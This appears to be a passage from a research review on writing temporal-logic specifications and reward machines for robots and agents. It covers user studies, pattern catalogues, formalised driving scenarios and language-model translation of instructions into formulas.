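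In the coffee errand, for example, the formulas with "always" and "until" differ on whether a run is acceptable if the robot delivers the coffee and then breaks a vase. PICK could show the user that run, and the user's judgment of it would settle the difference without the user having to read either formula.

In one experiment, 150 people with programming experience had to find the regular expression that matched a description of a text pattern. A third chose from a written list of candidates, and the rest judged examples, with or without the list in view. The table shows the percentage who found the right expression.

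| Pattern | Chose from the list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times of day | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Dates (no candidate was correct) | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |

Judging examples gave a large advantage on the first pattern and on dates, a smaller one on times if the list was hidden, and no significant advantage on variable names. The result for dates is directly relevant to the tendency to approve, because none of the candidates was correct. Only 26 per cent of people who read the list said so, although they had that option, while about two-thirds of those who judged examples eliminated every candidate.

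Prasad and colleagues also tried the method on LTL, with participants who knew essentially nothing about the logic. The candidates were formulas that people had written in the earlier studies of misconceptions. In their 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues reported a median of 8 judgements for a task with three candidates, 10 for one with seven, and 13 for one with nine. The novices could not read the formulas, but they were about as accurate as people trained in LTL had been in the earlier studies. This is notable, although the benchmark is not very demanding because the trained participants had made many mistakes. People were also not randomly assigned to the two groups.

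The method relies on formulas being precise rather than readable. From two formulas φ and ψ, software can form `φ and not ψ` and search for a trace that satisfies it, which it could not do with two English sentences. The user then has only the easier task of judging single traces. However, PICK looks mainly for differences between candidates, so if every candidate lets a delivery robot sit at its charging station forever, PICK may not show the user a trace in which that happens. Hurley and colleagues propose having software use STL's robustness score to search for runs that barely satisfy a specification. Such runs might reveal gaps that all the candidates share.

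Other researchers translate the formula back into English. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) acknowledges that untrained people cannot easily tell whether a generated formula matches their requirement, and considers using short explanations and timeline diagrams to help them. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) had software restate each generated STL formula in English. Participants could accept the restatement or describe what was wrong with it so that the software could try again, up to ten attempts in all. They accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions.

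An accepted formula can still be wrong. Experts checked 634 accepted formulas and found only five wrong, but a panel of language models, not people, had accepted them. Ye and Yin also simulated a judge who wrongly accepts a bad formula 10 per cent of the time. With one of the weaker translation models, the share of formulas accepted rose to 92 per cent, while the share correct fell from 76 to 62.5 per cent. With the strongest model, the share correct fell only from 99.5 to 97.4 per cent. The drop is larger for the weaker model because it produces more bad formulas for the judge to wrongly accept. After seeing five bad formulas in a row, such a judge has a 41 per cent chance of having accepted one.

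Nobody has measured how often people wrongly accept these restatements. Comparing a sentence with what one meant is probably easier than considering every path through a game, so the error rates from the 2023 experiment may not apply. But a restatement shows only what the formula contains. For the robot with the stationary opponent, it would read "reach the goal within 30 steps, and stay away from the opponent for the first 10", and the user would still have to consider what the robot might do at step 15, when it no longer has to avoid the opponent.

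## Specifications collected from practice, and simpler languages built from them

Researchers invented most of the formulas in the experiments described so far. Engineers and scientists have written specifications for their own projects, and several teams have collected them. Most of these specifications are short and follow a few standard forms, so a language much simpler than full LTL might be enough for many purposes, although the collections contain only objectives that somebody managed to formalise.

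### A survey of 555 specifications

In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett reported on 555 specifications from at least 35 sources. They took many from published papers, asked the builders of verification tools for others, and added some from student projects in Dwyer's course. The specifications were written to verify hardware, communication protocols, aircraft electronics, databases and similar systems, not to train agents.

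Dwyer and colleagues compared each specification by hand with eight patterns, and 511 specifications (92 per cent) matched one. The table shows the formula for each common pattern when the pattern applies to a whole run.

| Pattern | Meaning | Formula | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Whenever P happens, S follows | `always (P implies eventually S)` | 245 |
| Universality | P is true throughout | `always P` | 119 |
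| Absence | P never happens | `always (not P)` | 85 |
| Precedence | P happens only after S has happened | `(eventually P) implies ((not P) until (S and not P))` | 26 |
| Existence | P happens at least once | `eventually P` | 26 |
| Three rarer patterns | Chains of events, or a limited number of them | longer | 10 |
| No match | | | 44 |

The three most common patterns make up about four-fifths of the sample. All three formulas begin with "always". People left out this operator most often when they wrote formulas themselves, but a template includes it. The precedence formula is also true of runs in which P never happens, a case Czepa and colleagues overlooked when they wrote a formula for the same kind of rule.

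Each pattern also has a scope, which is the part of the run where it applies. The scope can be the whole run, the part before an event, the part after one, or the stretches between two events. Suppose a robot must stay out of the conference room between fetching coffee and reaching the office. This is the absence pattern with the scope "between":

`always ((coffee and not office and eventually office) implies ((not conference) until office))`

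The part before "implies" picks out the moments when the robot fetches coffee and will later reach the office. The part after it bans the conference room until the robot arrives. If the robot never reaches the office, the formula is true however often the robot carries coffee through a meeting. A fifth scope, "after–until", applies even if the closing event never comes:

`always ((coffee and not office) implies (((not conference) until office) or always (not conference)))`

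The English sentence is ambiguous about which formula is right, but a designer who has to pick a scope from a list will at least notice the ambiguity.

Dwyer and colleagues open their paper with a much harder requirement. Between the time someone calls a lift to a floor and the time its doors open there, the lift may arrive at that floor at most twice. The LTL formula for this has five nested "until" operators. The requirement fits the pattern for a limited number of events, which appeared only once in the survey. Formulas this hard to read seem rare in practice, although that may be partly because people avoid requirements that are so hard to write.

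Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the 555 specifications, including 139 that they wrote after developing the patterns. All 139 matched a pattern. Excluding them lowers the share that matched from 92 per cent to 89 per cent (372 of 416), so the high share does not depend on them.

Dwyer and colleagues believed that patterns would make specifications easier to learn, quicker to write and more often correct, but acknowledged that only experiments with people could establish this. *Events in Property Patterns*, which extends their system, nevertheless states that the patterns "enable non-experts to read and write formal specifications for realistic systems". Czepa and colleagues later ran an experiment in Vienna in which computer science students wrote specifications, and the results gave some support to the claim about correctness.

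### Patterns for robots

Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) made a similar catalogue for mobile robots in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*. They collected 245 mission requirements from papers published in four leading robotics venues over five years and derived 22 patterns, for tasks such as patrolling, visiting places in order and reacting to an event. They then tested the patterns on 1,251 formal specifications, mostly from two software environments for programming robots. The patterns could produce 1,154 of these, again 92 per cent.

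One of their examples shows why a robot designer might want a template. An expert who wants the robot to visit the kitchen and then the office might write `eventually (kitchen and eventually office)`. This formula also allows the robot to visit the office first, then the kitchen, and then the office again. If the robot must not enter the office before the kitchen, the designer has to add `(not office) until kitchen`. The coffee errand has the same form but doesn't need the addition, because visiting the office early without coffee breaks no rule.

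Menghi and colleagues checked their templates by inspection, in simulation and on two real robots. These tests show that the templates produce the behaviour described, but not whether a designer would choose the right template.

Space missions needed additions to the catalogue. For *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) reviewed 30 sources and formalised 116 requirements from 14 of them. Existing robot patterns covered many of these, but the team had to define several variants and five new patterns, such as regaining a lost connection and keeping out of a zone.

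### What a collection leaves out

Surveys of formal specifications can include only those that someone has written, so they miss the objectives that nobody managed to formalise. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe writing specifications as tedious and error-prone, and the shortage of them as a major bottleneck for formal methods. Nobody knows what proportion of all the things designers want from their robots the patterns cover. If designers wanted 1,000 things and formalised 300, and 92 per cent of those 300 fit a pattern, the patterns would cover 276 of the 1,000, or 28 per cent.

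Menghi and colleagues began with requirements in ordinary language, which reduces the problem, but they included only papers whose titles suggested robot movement and that stated a requirement about movement. They also removed keywords that named only an action, such as "balance". The catalogue therefore covers where robots go and when they act, but includes little about how well they do things.

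People who haven't been asked to formalise anything express different wishes. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) designed a program for asking questions about an agent's behaviour. They first let people describe in their own words what they would like to see a game-playing frog do. Answers included "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" and "The Frog can jump longer". Amitai and colleagues found that such requests were often too ambiguous for a formal system, though they do not report how many were. A survey of finished formulas would have missed all the ambiguous ones.

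### Turning "dangerous" into a formula

ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated vehicles, includes 24 critical highway scenarios. They combine three kinds of road section, two behaviours of the vehicle under test (staying in its lane or changing lanes) and four behaviours of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating or decelerating). The team behind *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* wrote a signal-temporal-logic formula for each. All 24 have the form

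`initially_safe and road_section and disturbance`

Every disturbance has to lead to danger, so the team needed a formula for `danger`. They used a distance from a framework called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). It is the smallest gap at which the rear car can still avoid a crash by braking comfortably if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. For cars in the same lane it is

d = vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

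or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear driver's reaction time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is its comfortable braking rate and B is the front car's hardest braking rate. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during the reaction time if it accelerates throughout. The third is the distance it then needs to stop, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

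The team set ρ to 0.6 seconds and a, b and B to 5, 6 and 8 metres per second squared. With both cars at 100 km/h, the formula gives 16.7 + 0.9 + 78.9 − 48.2, or about 48 metres. Other values give very different answers:

| Values | Smallest safe gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| The team's | 48 m |
| Reaction time of 1 second instead of 0.6 | 72 m |
| Comfortable braking rate of 4 instead of 6 | 88 m |

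The team chose the comfortable braking rate so that the result would roughly match a German rule of thumb, which sets the safe gap in metres at half the speed in kilometres per hour. At that rate a car stops from 100 km/h in 4.6 seconds, which is harder braking than most passengers would find comfortable. The equation defines "dangerous" exactly, but the number it gives is based on a convention among drivers.

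The team also chose to treat two cars as in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The danger may have to last for a minimum time, and the team got similar results with 0 and 0.6 seconds. The cars must also be safe for a while before the danger begins. Early drafts lacked this condition, so most of the disturbance formulas were trivially true of some recordings, such as those that began with two cars already too close.

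### Why logicians needed a debugger

An early definition of danger was also too loose and matched many recordings in which the other car hardly mattered. The team found the problem by using STL Debugger, a program that some of them had helped develop, which can construct a run that satisfies a given formula. For the early definition, it produced a run in which the two cars were too far apart to affect each other.

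The team understood the temporal operators, so better knowledge of the logic would not have prevented this mistake. People who think about dangerous driving imagine cars close together, so they are unlikely to test the definition on cars far apart. The program can produce any run that satisfies the formula, including one nobody would think of. It can also compare two drafts by constructing a run that satisfies one and violates the other, much as PICK does with competing formulas.

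Meaningful names make formulas easier to read only if their definitions match what the names suggest. In the paper's finished formulas, `fasterThan(a, b)` means that b is faster than a, and `aheadOf(a, b)` means that b is ahead of a, so a reader who treats the names as English will understand both backwards.

The team tested seven of the 24 formulas on drone recordings of German highways. Danger arose after a safe period in 32,398 recordings of pairs of cars, and 74 per cent of these matched at least one formula. After the team loosened its reading of "acceleration", "deceleration" and "ahead", the share rose to 96 per cent. The formulas never matched a recording without danger, but this was guaranteed because the team used the same definition of danger to select the recordings. Nobody judged independently whether the situations were dangerous.

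Two other teams had counted cut-ins in the same collection of recordings, using different definitions:

| Definition of a cut-in | Number found |
|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues: a car moves in ahead, less than 4 seconds from a collision | 144 |
| Schneider and colleagues: a car moves in ahead, leaving a gap of less than 2 seconds | 7,219 |
| Zlocki and colleagues: a car moves in within a set distance, with no test for danger | 1,017 |
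| The RSS distance, including cars that move in behind | 9,364 |

The largest count is 65 times the smallest. These definitions are all precise, but that doesn't show which one matches what people mean by a dangerous cut-in.

### Traffic law, tidiness and consideration

Researchers have also put traffic law into temporal logic. Maierhofer and colleagues formalised selected German rules for interstates in 2020 and for intersections in 2022, and Krasowski and Althoff formalised rules for ships in 2021. Such rules mostly use "always", because drivers must obey them at every moment. The studies of road rules measured how many recorded vehicles complied. A low figure could mean either that drivers break the rule or that the formula is stricter than the law.

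A list of formalised rules does not show which rules the researchers considered and abandoned. Some parts of the law look much harder to formalise than others. For example, the first section of the German road traffic regulations requires everyone on the road to show constant care and mutual consideration. This could be written as `always considerate`, which has one operator and is easy to read, but a driver could learn what the rule requires only from the definition of `considerate`.

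The same is true of a household robot whose objective is `eventually always tidy`. Temporal operators can express that the room must become tidy and stay so, but they don't define whether an open book on a desk is untidy, or whether that depends on its owner still reading it. Programs that learn LTL formulas from examples have the same difficulty. The ones that Neider and Roy survey search for formulas built from propositions that someone has already supplied.

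"Dangerous" was easier to define than "tidy" because people agree that collisions are the harm to avoid, and a designer can use physics to calculate the gap between cars needed to avoid them. Tidiness has no agreed outcome from which to calculate a threshold. A designer could train a classifier on photographs that people have labelled, but the reader of the formula would then have to trust a neural network, which can make the detector errors described earlier.

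Numerical reward functions have the same problem, since a bonus for tidiness also needs a definition of "tidy". A formula at least keeps the disputed definition in one place. In the driving formulas, an engineer who would rather define `danger` by time to collision can change that definition and leave the rest unchanged.

### Testing more than success

Researchers who train robots usually report how often a robot completes its task, and this success rate depends on how they define completion. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) present a program that checks simulated robots against signal-temporal-logic formulas as the robots work, and use it to examine robots controlled by several published neural networks.

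In one task, a robot has to put two mugs on two plates. The benchmark stops a run and counts it as a success as soon as the mugs are in position. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let 47 successful runs of one network continue for another second and checked whether the goal remained true throughout, a condition that needs only one temporal operator. The goal remained true in only 16. In one of the other runs, the mug touched the plate while the robot was still holding it, and the robot then lifted it again. Some of these robots might have put the mug back later, so the 31 runs were not necessarily all failures, but the benchmark had stopped them too early to tell.

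Scoring each run with signal temporal logic also showed that some failures were questionable. In the same task, another network failed in 5 of 50 runs, all within 4 millimetres of the benchmark's threshold. In all five, both mugs were resting on their plates. Counting these runs as successes raises the network's success rate from 90 to 100 per cent, matching a competitor that had appeared better.

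A third test concerned force. Two networks turned on a stove and placed a pot on it in 49 and 50 out of 50 runs. In 42 and 47 of these successful runs, the robot pressed the stove's button with more than 140 newtons, a limit that Mensah and Kress-Gazit took from a standard for robots that work alongside people. A brief push may not matter, so they wrote a second condition that required the force to stay below 280 newtons and, whenever it exceeded 140, to fall back below 140 within half a second. Only 15 and 12 runs violated this condition. The temporal operator helped separate brief pushes from sustained ones, but someone still had to choose 280 newtons and half a second.

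The program reads positions and forces directly from the simulator, and Mensah and Kress-Gazit leave physical robots, with their imperfect sensors, for future work.

### Templates and structured English

If most specifications follow a few patterns, software can offer those patterns and hide the logic. Menghi and colleagues built a program called PsAlM, in which a designer combines robot patterns in a restricted form of English and the software produces the formula. Etumi and colleagues used FRET, a NASA program with a similar language. A requirement in FRET has fields for the mode of operation, the condition, the component, the timing and the required response. For a spacecraft that carries a smaller satellite to Mercury, the team wrote

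`Upon polar_orbit_reached BepiColombo shall immediately satisfy release_MMO`

Anyone can read this sentence, and FRET gives it one exact meaning in temporal logic. The mission documents often left out timing, so Etumi and colleagues mostly inferred it from what they knew of the mission. FRET has a field for timing, which reminds the writer to consider it, although the field can be left blank.

Structured English is easy to read, but like the English restatements of formulas described earlier, it does not show what a requirement leaves out. According to one document, a blue light on Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the International Space Station, tells the crew that the robot's microphone is on. The formal version requires the light to be on whenever the robot is recording sound, so a light that never goes off meets the requirement but tells the crew nothing. Another requirement is meant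 to keep small satellites inside a two-metre cube, and its condition is `x<2 & y<2 & z<2`. If the coordinates can be negative, a satellite five metres outside the cube on the negative side also satisfies it.

### Questions from drop-down menus

After the ambiguous requests about the frog, Amitai and colleagues restricted their language further, first to a written template and then to drop-down menus. In the version for a simulated highway, the user chooses how a video clip should start, how it should end, and one condition that changes or stays the same in between. The software translates these choices into a finite-trace LTL formula and searches recordings of the agent for matching clips. For example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout.

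With menus, the designer of the interface has to get the logic right once for everybody. The team's formula for the earlier written template was

`start implies ((not disallowed) until end)`

Used as a search query, this formula also returns every clip that does not begin in the start state, because the implication is then trivially true. The final version joins the conditions with "and" instead. An error like this in a template would affect every user, but an expert can also correct it for all of them at once.

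In the first user study, the multiple-choice test described earlier, about 90 per cent of the lay participants answered correctly on four of the six questions. Two kinds of mistake caused about 90 per cent of the wrong answers. Some people confused being behind a car with being in front of one, a problem with a proposition. Others misunderstood or ignored the condition on what happens between start and end, the part of the query that most needs temporal logic.

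The second study involved 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. They had to work out what made a simulated car suddenly try to hit others. The trigger was being in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. Eight students used the menus, and five watched clips that an existing program had selected as important. After two sample videos, each student guessed the trigger, then tested the guess with the assigned program. On a scale from 0 to 3, the menu group's average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9, while the other group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Four of the eight menu users ended with exactly the right answer, compared with one of the other five. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and the first author interviewed every participant, but being able to request a particular situation plausibly helps people test an idea.

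Asking about an agent is easier than giving it an objective. If a query lacks a condition, the user sees some irrelevant clips and can add it, but an agent may learn to exploit the gap if its objective lacks one. A query also succeeds when it finds one useful clip, whereas an objective has to rule out every unacceptable run. One student in the second study confused the two, adding an end state to challenge the car and see whether it would crash, and the interviewer had to explain that the program only finds matching recordings.

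### What the restrictions cost

The highway menus allow 30,000 queries, while LTLf has infinitely many formulas. A user cannot ask for a car that goes from lane 1 to lane 4 and back, although the formula is only `lane1 and eventually (lane4 and eventually lane1)`. An earlier version of the interface allowed such intermediate stages. Students in the second study asked for them, and for ways to combine several conditions and to exclude a state.

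Other requests were about vocabulary. Lay participants wanted to specify the car's speed and its distance from other cars, and to see how it dealt with emergency vehicles, but the propositions an expert had chosen in advance did not cover these. More temporal operators would not have filled the gap. For speed and distance, the expert would have to add propositions such as `fast` and `close` and set the threshold at which each becomes true.

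Adding options also has a drawback, because several participants already found the menus too complicated and asked for fewer choices. Dwyer and colleagues faced the same trade-off with their catalogue, since each additional pattern covers more requirements but makes the right one harder to find. Patterns may also lead people to write kinds of specifications they would not otherwise have tried. After Dwyer and colleagues developed the patterns, the share of specifications that applied to only part of a run rose from 5 to 33 per cent among those that they and their associates wrote. But this group may not be typical of other users, and their projects may have changed as well.

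## Tests of automatic translation from ordinary language

Templates and menus are easy to use because they limit what a person can ask for. Other researchers remove this limit by letting people state a goal in their own words and having a language model write the formula or reward machine. People then don't have to write temporal logic by hand, which even trained people often get wrong, but someone still has to check whether the model's formula expresses what the person meant.

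### From a sentence to a formula

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example of telling a robot to visit street 5 without ever entering parking lot 2. A full translation system would handle it in five steps:

- Software identifies the propositions, here `street_5` and `parking_lot_2`.
- A language model produces a candidate formula, `eventually street_5 and always (not parking_lot_2)`.
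- Software checks that the candidate obeys the grammar of LTL and that some trace could satisfy it.
- The user sees the candidate, often restated in English, and accepts or rejects it.
- After a rejection, the model revises the formula and the user looks again.

Not every system includes all five. Schön and colleagues leave the user out because their translator is for robots that must act on new instructions immediately. The software in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) computes a controller for the robot only after the user has confirmed the requirement.

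The earliest translators parsed restricted English, and later ones were neural networks that learned from pairs of sentences and formulas. Since about 2023, most have used large language models. Well-known early examples of these are nl2spec, which works interactively with the user, NL2TL, and Lang2LTL, which handles navigation commands for robots. These three now serve mainly as baselines. Lang2LTL produced a formula with the right meaning for 2 per cent of the harder sentences in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), and NL2TL did so for 7 per cent.

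Automatic checks catch only some mistakes. In the same tests, the older general-purpose model GPT-4o, given five worked examples, wrote valid LTL 78 per cent of the time, but its formula had the right meaning only 15 per cent of the time. Its main fault was that it often used proposition names that did not match the ones supplied, or invented new ones. Software can reject a name that is not on the list, but it can't detect that `street_6` should have been `street_5`.

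A satisfiability check can also miss errors of meaning. For the coffee errand, it would accept `eventually coffee and eventually office and always (not decoration)`, even though this formula lets the robot visit the office before it fetches the coffee.

Schön and colleagues' main translator always produces grammatically valid LTL. It answers a fixed list of questions about the instruction, such as "Must the robot never go to a certain place?", and an ordinary program assembles the formula from the answers. Even an instruction that the translator completely fails to interpret therefore yields a grammatical formula. If the answers select no requirement, the output is `true`, which every possible run satisfies.

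### Four ways to score a translation

The simplest scoring rule compares the output with a reference formula symbol by symbol. This rejects some correct translations, because the same condition can be written in many ways. A better rule tests for logical equivalence, using software to check whether exactly the same traces satisfy both formulas. A third option is to give the formula to a robot and see whether the robot completes the task.

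The table applies these rules to the coffee errand. The reference formula is `eventually (coffee and eventually office) and always (not decoration)`, and the coffee machine is on the robot's way to the office.

| Output | Exact match | Equivalence | Robot completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference with its two main clauses swapped | wrong | right | yes |
| `eventually coffee and eventually office and always (not decoration)` | wrong | wrong | yes, because it passes the coffee first |
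| The reference itself, but a detector mistakes the storeroom for the office | right | right | no |

Task success is therefore an imperfect measure of translation accuracy, because an agent can succeed with a wrong formula on a map that doesn't expose the error, or fail with a correct formula because something else went wrong.

For some logics, researchers use a language model to judge whether two formulas are equivalent. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) does this for a logic about what groups of agents can bring about. An output counts as correct if it matches the reference formula exactly or if the judge rates the two as equivalent. The researchers compared six judges with human experts and chose the one that agreed with them most. The score is still only as reliable as the judge, which could make the same error as the translator in interpreting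 a sentence. LTL doesn't require a language model as judge, because software can decide exactly whether two LTL formulas are equivalent.

Equivalence still treats all errors alike. One command for a simulated mine rover is to place an explosive charge and leave the blast zone within 60 seconds. The formula for the escape is

`always (explosive implies ((not deadline_60) until (not blast_zone)))`

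If a translator writes `deadline_120` instead of `deadline_60`, the rover may stay in the blast zone for twice as long as intended. On a benchmark, this error counts the same as one that makes the rover miss a photograph.

### The strongest results for temporal logic

Schön and colleagues scored translators by equivalence on three sets of instructions. The first has 678 instructions for a robot that visits numbered places and handles numbered objects. The second has 1,992 sentences about five colours, whose formulas have shapes absent from the training data. The third has 599 commands for the mine rover, each combining up to three requirements from eleven families. The table gives the percentage of correct translations.

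| Translator | Numbered places | New formula shapes | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Question-based translator | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Best small language model, with training on the task | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Best small language model, without it | 57.5 | 38.0 | 33.7 |

The two large commercial models at the top ran only once on each set. The question-based translator and the small models below them run on a laptop. All of these systems received a list of candidate propositions with each instruction, so most of the first step was already done.

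Translation accuracy depends far more on the kind of sentence than on which of the two best models is used. On commands for the rover, which has 36 fixed propositions and a limited set of requirements, the best model made about 17 errors in 599. That error rate is low for a benchmark but high for work with explosives. Someone who gave the rover 20 commands a day could expect a wrong formula about every other day.

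Models still have difficulty translating sentences into complicated formulas. Bayat and colleagues tested models on 5,900 sentences for 897 different requirements, some with nine nested temporal operators. Even with examples in the prompt, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 69 per cent correctly, and GPT-5.5 translated 67 per cent. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested.

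The same models did little better on an older benchmark with much simpler formulas, for which researchers had reported accuracies of 95 to 100 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76 per cent with examples and 69 per cent without, but the benchmark has only 42 distinct formulas, so the difference is only three formulas (32 versus 29).

People make many errors too. Even the LTL researchers whom Greenman and colleagues tested got more than a quarter of their short formulas wrong, so it is doubtful that a typical engineer writing by hand would do better than a language model. Because the models were tested on different sentences, these results don't show that they now write LTL better than specialists.

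Translating into signal temporal logic (STL) requires measured values, physical units and thresholds. *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out that most work has concerned logics with yes-or-no propositions, which need none of these. To translate "stay well away from people for the next minute", the translator has to pick a distance, and it may also have to turn the minute into 600 steps if the controller takes ten readings a second. The strongest model that Ye and Yin tested got almost all its STL formulas right after feedback, but that result measures only how well a formula fits the request, and a request that gives no distance has no correct number.

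### Sentences made from formulas

Testing a translator requires sentences whose correct formulas are known, and the easiest way to get them is to start from the formulas. Bayat and colleagues used software to generate random formulas and turn each one into English with fixed phrases, such as "always φ holds". Three language models then reworded these sentences. This produces thousands of sentence-formula pairs, but the sentences are in several ways easier to translate than real requests.

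Each test sentence was derived from a formula, so it has a translation. It mentions every condition in the formula and uses the same propositions. A person who wants a tidy kitchen starts without a formula, a list of conditions, or a set of propositions, and may want something that the available propositions can't express.

The rewording also introduces errors. Bayat and colleagues inspected each reworded sentence that all the tested models failed on, and corrected it where necessary. They rewrote 29 per cent of the reworded sentences, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. The corrections were probably justified, but this selection rule could raise scores much more easily than lower them. They would not have inspected a badly reworded sentence if one model happened to translate it back into the original formula.

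Random formulas also make the test harder in one respect. People are unlikely to ask a robot for nine nested temporal conditions, so a model that fails on these may still handle ordinary requests. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles ordinary requests, and could be too high or too low.

Requirements that engineers wrote for their own purposes would be a fairer test, but they are scarce. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* compares six models on 15 requirements taken from a collection of requirements documents. With so few, each requirement accounts for almost 7 percentage points of a model's score. The researchers also chose requirements that inherently involve time, so the sample leaves out requests that may have no good temporal formula.

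Even when a sentence is realistic, a system must still connect its words to things in the environment. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) argues that earlier benchmarks, on which systems had near-perfect scores, tested only the logical part of the task and not whether a system could find the right propositions in a new environment. Its benchmark provides correct answers for each stage, so researchers can see where a translation went wrong.

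### Generated reward machines

Language models can also write reward machines. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) gave a 31-billion-parameter model twelve tasks, such as "Pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball, in that order." The model first listed the propositions needed for all the tasks in an environment. It then split each task into parts, wrote a small machine for each part and combined the machines.

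They ran the process ten times per task and compared each result with an expert's machine. In 114 of 120 runs, the two machines gave the same results on every trace. The other six outputs were malformed, which is the best kind of failure because software can detect it and run the process again. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 runs succeeded.

These are the best figures here for any kind of specification, but the 120 runs used only twelve sentences, so they are not independent tests. If the model would mistranslate one in five sentences of this kind, a random set of twelve would still include none of them about 7 per cent of the time. The sentences also state order and prohibitions unusually explicitly, much like formulas written out in English.

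The generated machines may be harder to read than the tasks suggest. Parac and Ardon have the model include facts about the environment, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open. This keeps the machine from moving to its final state when a faulty detector reports an open drawer too early. But the diagram then combines what the user wants with how the environment works, and the definition of a reward machine doesn't distinguish the two.

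Training results for the same system come from agents that learned with the expert's machines, so they do not test the generated ones. They do show that a robot can often fail even when its machine is correct. In one task, the robot had to close a drawer and a window and lock both. It succeeded in 97 per cent of runs with perfect labels, but in only 53 per cent when a vision model supplied the labels, because that model often failed to recognise a closed drawer or window.

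*ARM-FM* (2025) describes another system that builds reward machines from text and an image. Its agents also receive a numerical encoding of a written description of each machine state. The wording of these descriptions therefore influences what the agent learns, and a misleading one could impair the agent's learning as well as confuse the reader.

### Reward programs from the same instructions

A designer can also skip temporal logic and have the language model write reward functions as program code. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* for agents that work through a series of subtasks. Their system writes one program that rewards the choice of the next subtask, given the current state and the previous subtask, and another that rewards how the agent carries out a subtask.

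In one simulated kitchen, an agent has to bring apples and eggs from a table to a sink. The user also wants it to alternate between the two, and to avoid a stool whenever it is fetching or delivering an egg. The first program handles the alternation and the second handles the stool. A single ordinary reward function cannot express the alternation here, because the state does not record what the agent delivered last. Reward machines solve the same memory problem, but the first program's solution is more limited. It uses only the previous subtask, so it can't require the agent to deliver an apple after every third egg unless the state contains a count.

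Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o write 24 candidates of each kind for each environment. They discarded those that did not run or that kept the agent from completing its task. In the apples-and-eggs kitchen, 62.5 per cent of the remaining two-program candidates and none of the single-program ones produced agents that followed both wishes as well as possible. Some of the single-program candidates penalised being near the stool only when the agent picked up or put down an egg, although the instruction applied to the whole journey.

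The user study had 30 non-expert participants, 15 for a rescue game and 15 for a cooking game. They watched videos of the trained agents and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the written wishes.

| Wish | One program | Two programs |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: deliver all supplies of one type before the next | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue: all wishes together | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Cooking: chop the ingredients in a given order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

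Encouragingly, the participants could tell the agents apart without reading anything formal. But they judged only a few runs, much as someone might judge a formula by a few traces, and a video can't show what the agent would do in situations that did not arise. Even among the two-program candidates for the rescue game, only 54 per cent received a perfect overall rating from every participant, so someone has to choose among them.

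A programmer can read the two short programs and see that a condition is missing, such as the one about the journey. But the programmer can't tell from the code what the agent will do, because each program's output is added to a separate reward for completing the task. The designer has to compare the sizes of the bonuses and penalties, as with any numerical reward. A formula with the clause `always (carrying_egg implies not near_stool)` would not require this comparison, although an agent might still fail to learn to follow it.

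### What people leave unsaid

All of these tests begin with an instruction that states what the person wants. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied what people put into instructions. Fifty participants watched videos of 15 household-style tasks and wrote what they would tell another person to do for each one, producing 750 instructions.

Xu and Wu divided each task into single manipulations, each with an action, an object and a destination. They then counted how many of these elements each instruction contained.

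| Measure | One manipulation | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Share of actions, objects and destinations mentioned in some form | 95% | 74% |
| Share named directly | 89% | 27% |
| Separately described steps, as a share of all manipulations | 100% | 21% |

As tasks grew, people summarised them. "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" may stand for four manipulations, which nobody can list without looking at the table. A translator with a camera could list them, and picking the wrong objects would be a mistranslation, since the instruction and the scene together determine which objects to move. But if the instruction is "Put the mug away" and several places would do, neither the words nor the picture shows which place the person had in mind.

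Xu and Wu measured how much each kind of gap in the instructions lowered the success rate of robots whose neural networks act on instructions directly, without any formula. The best of three networks completed only 38 per cent of 120 simulated tasks when the instructions spelled everything out, so gaps were not the only cause of failure. Its success rate fell by 3 percentage points when it had to identify objects from the scene, by 11 when the instruction left out objects or destinations, and by 15 when the instruction gave only a general purpose.

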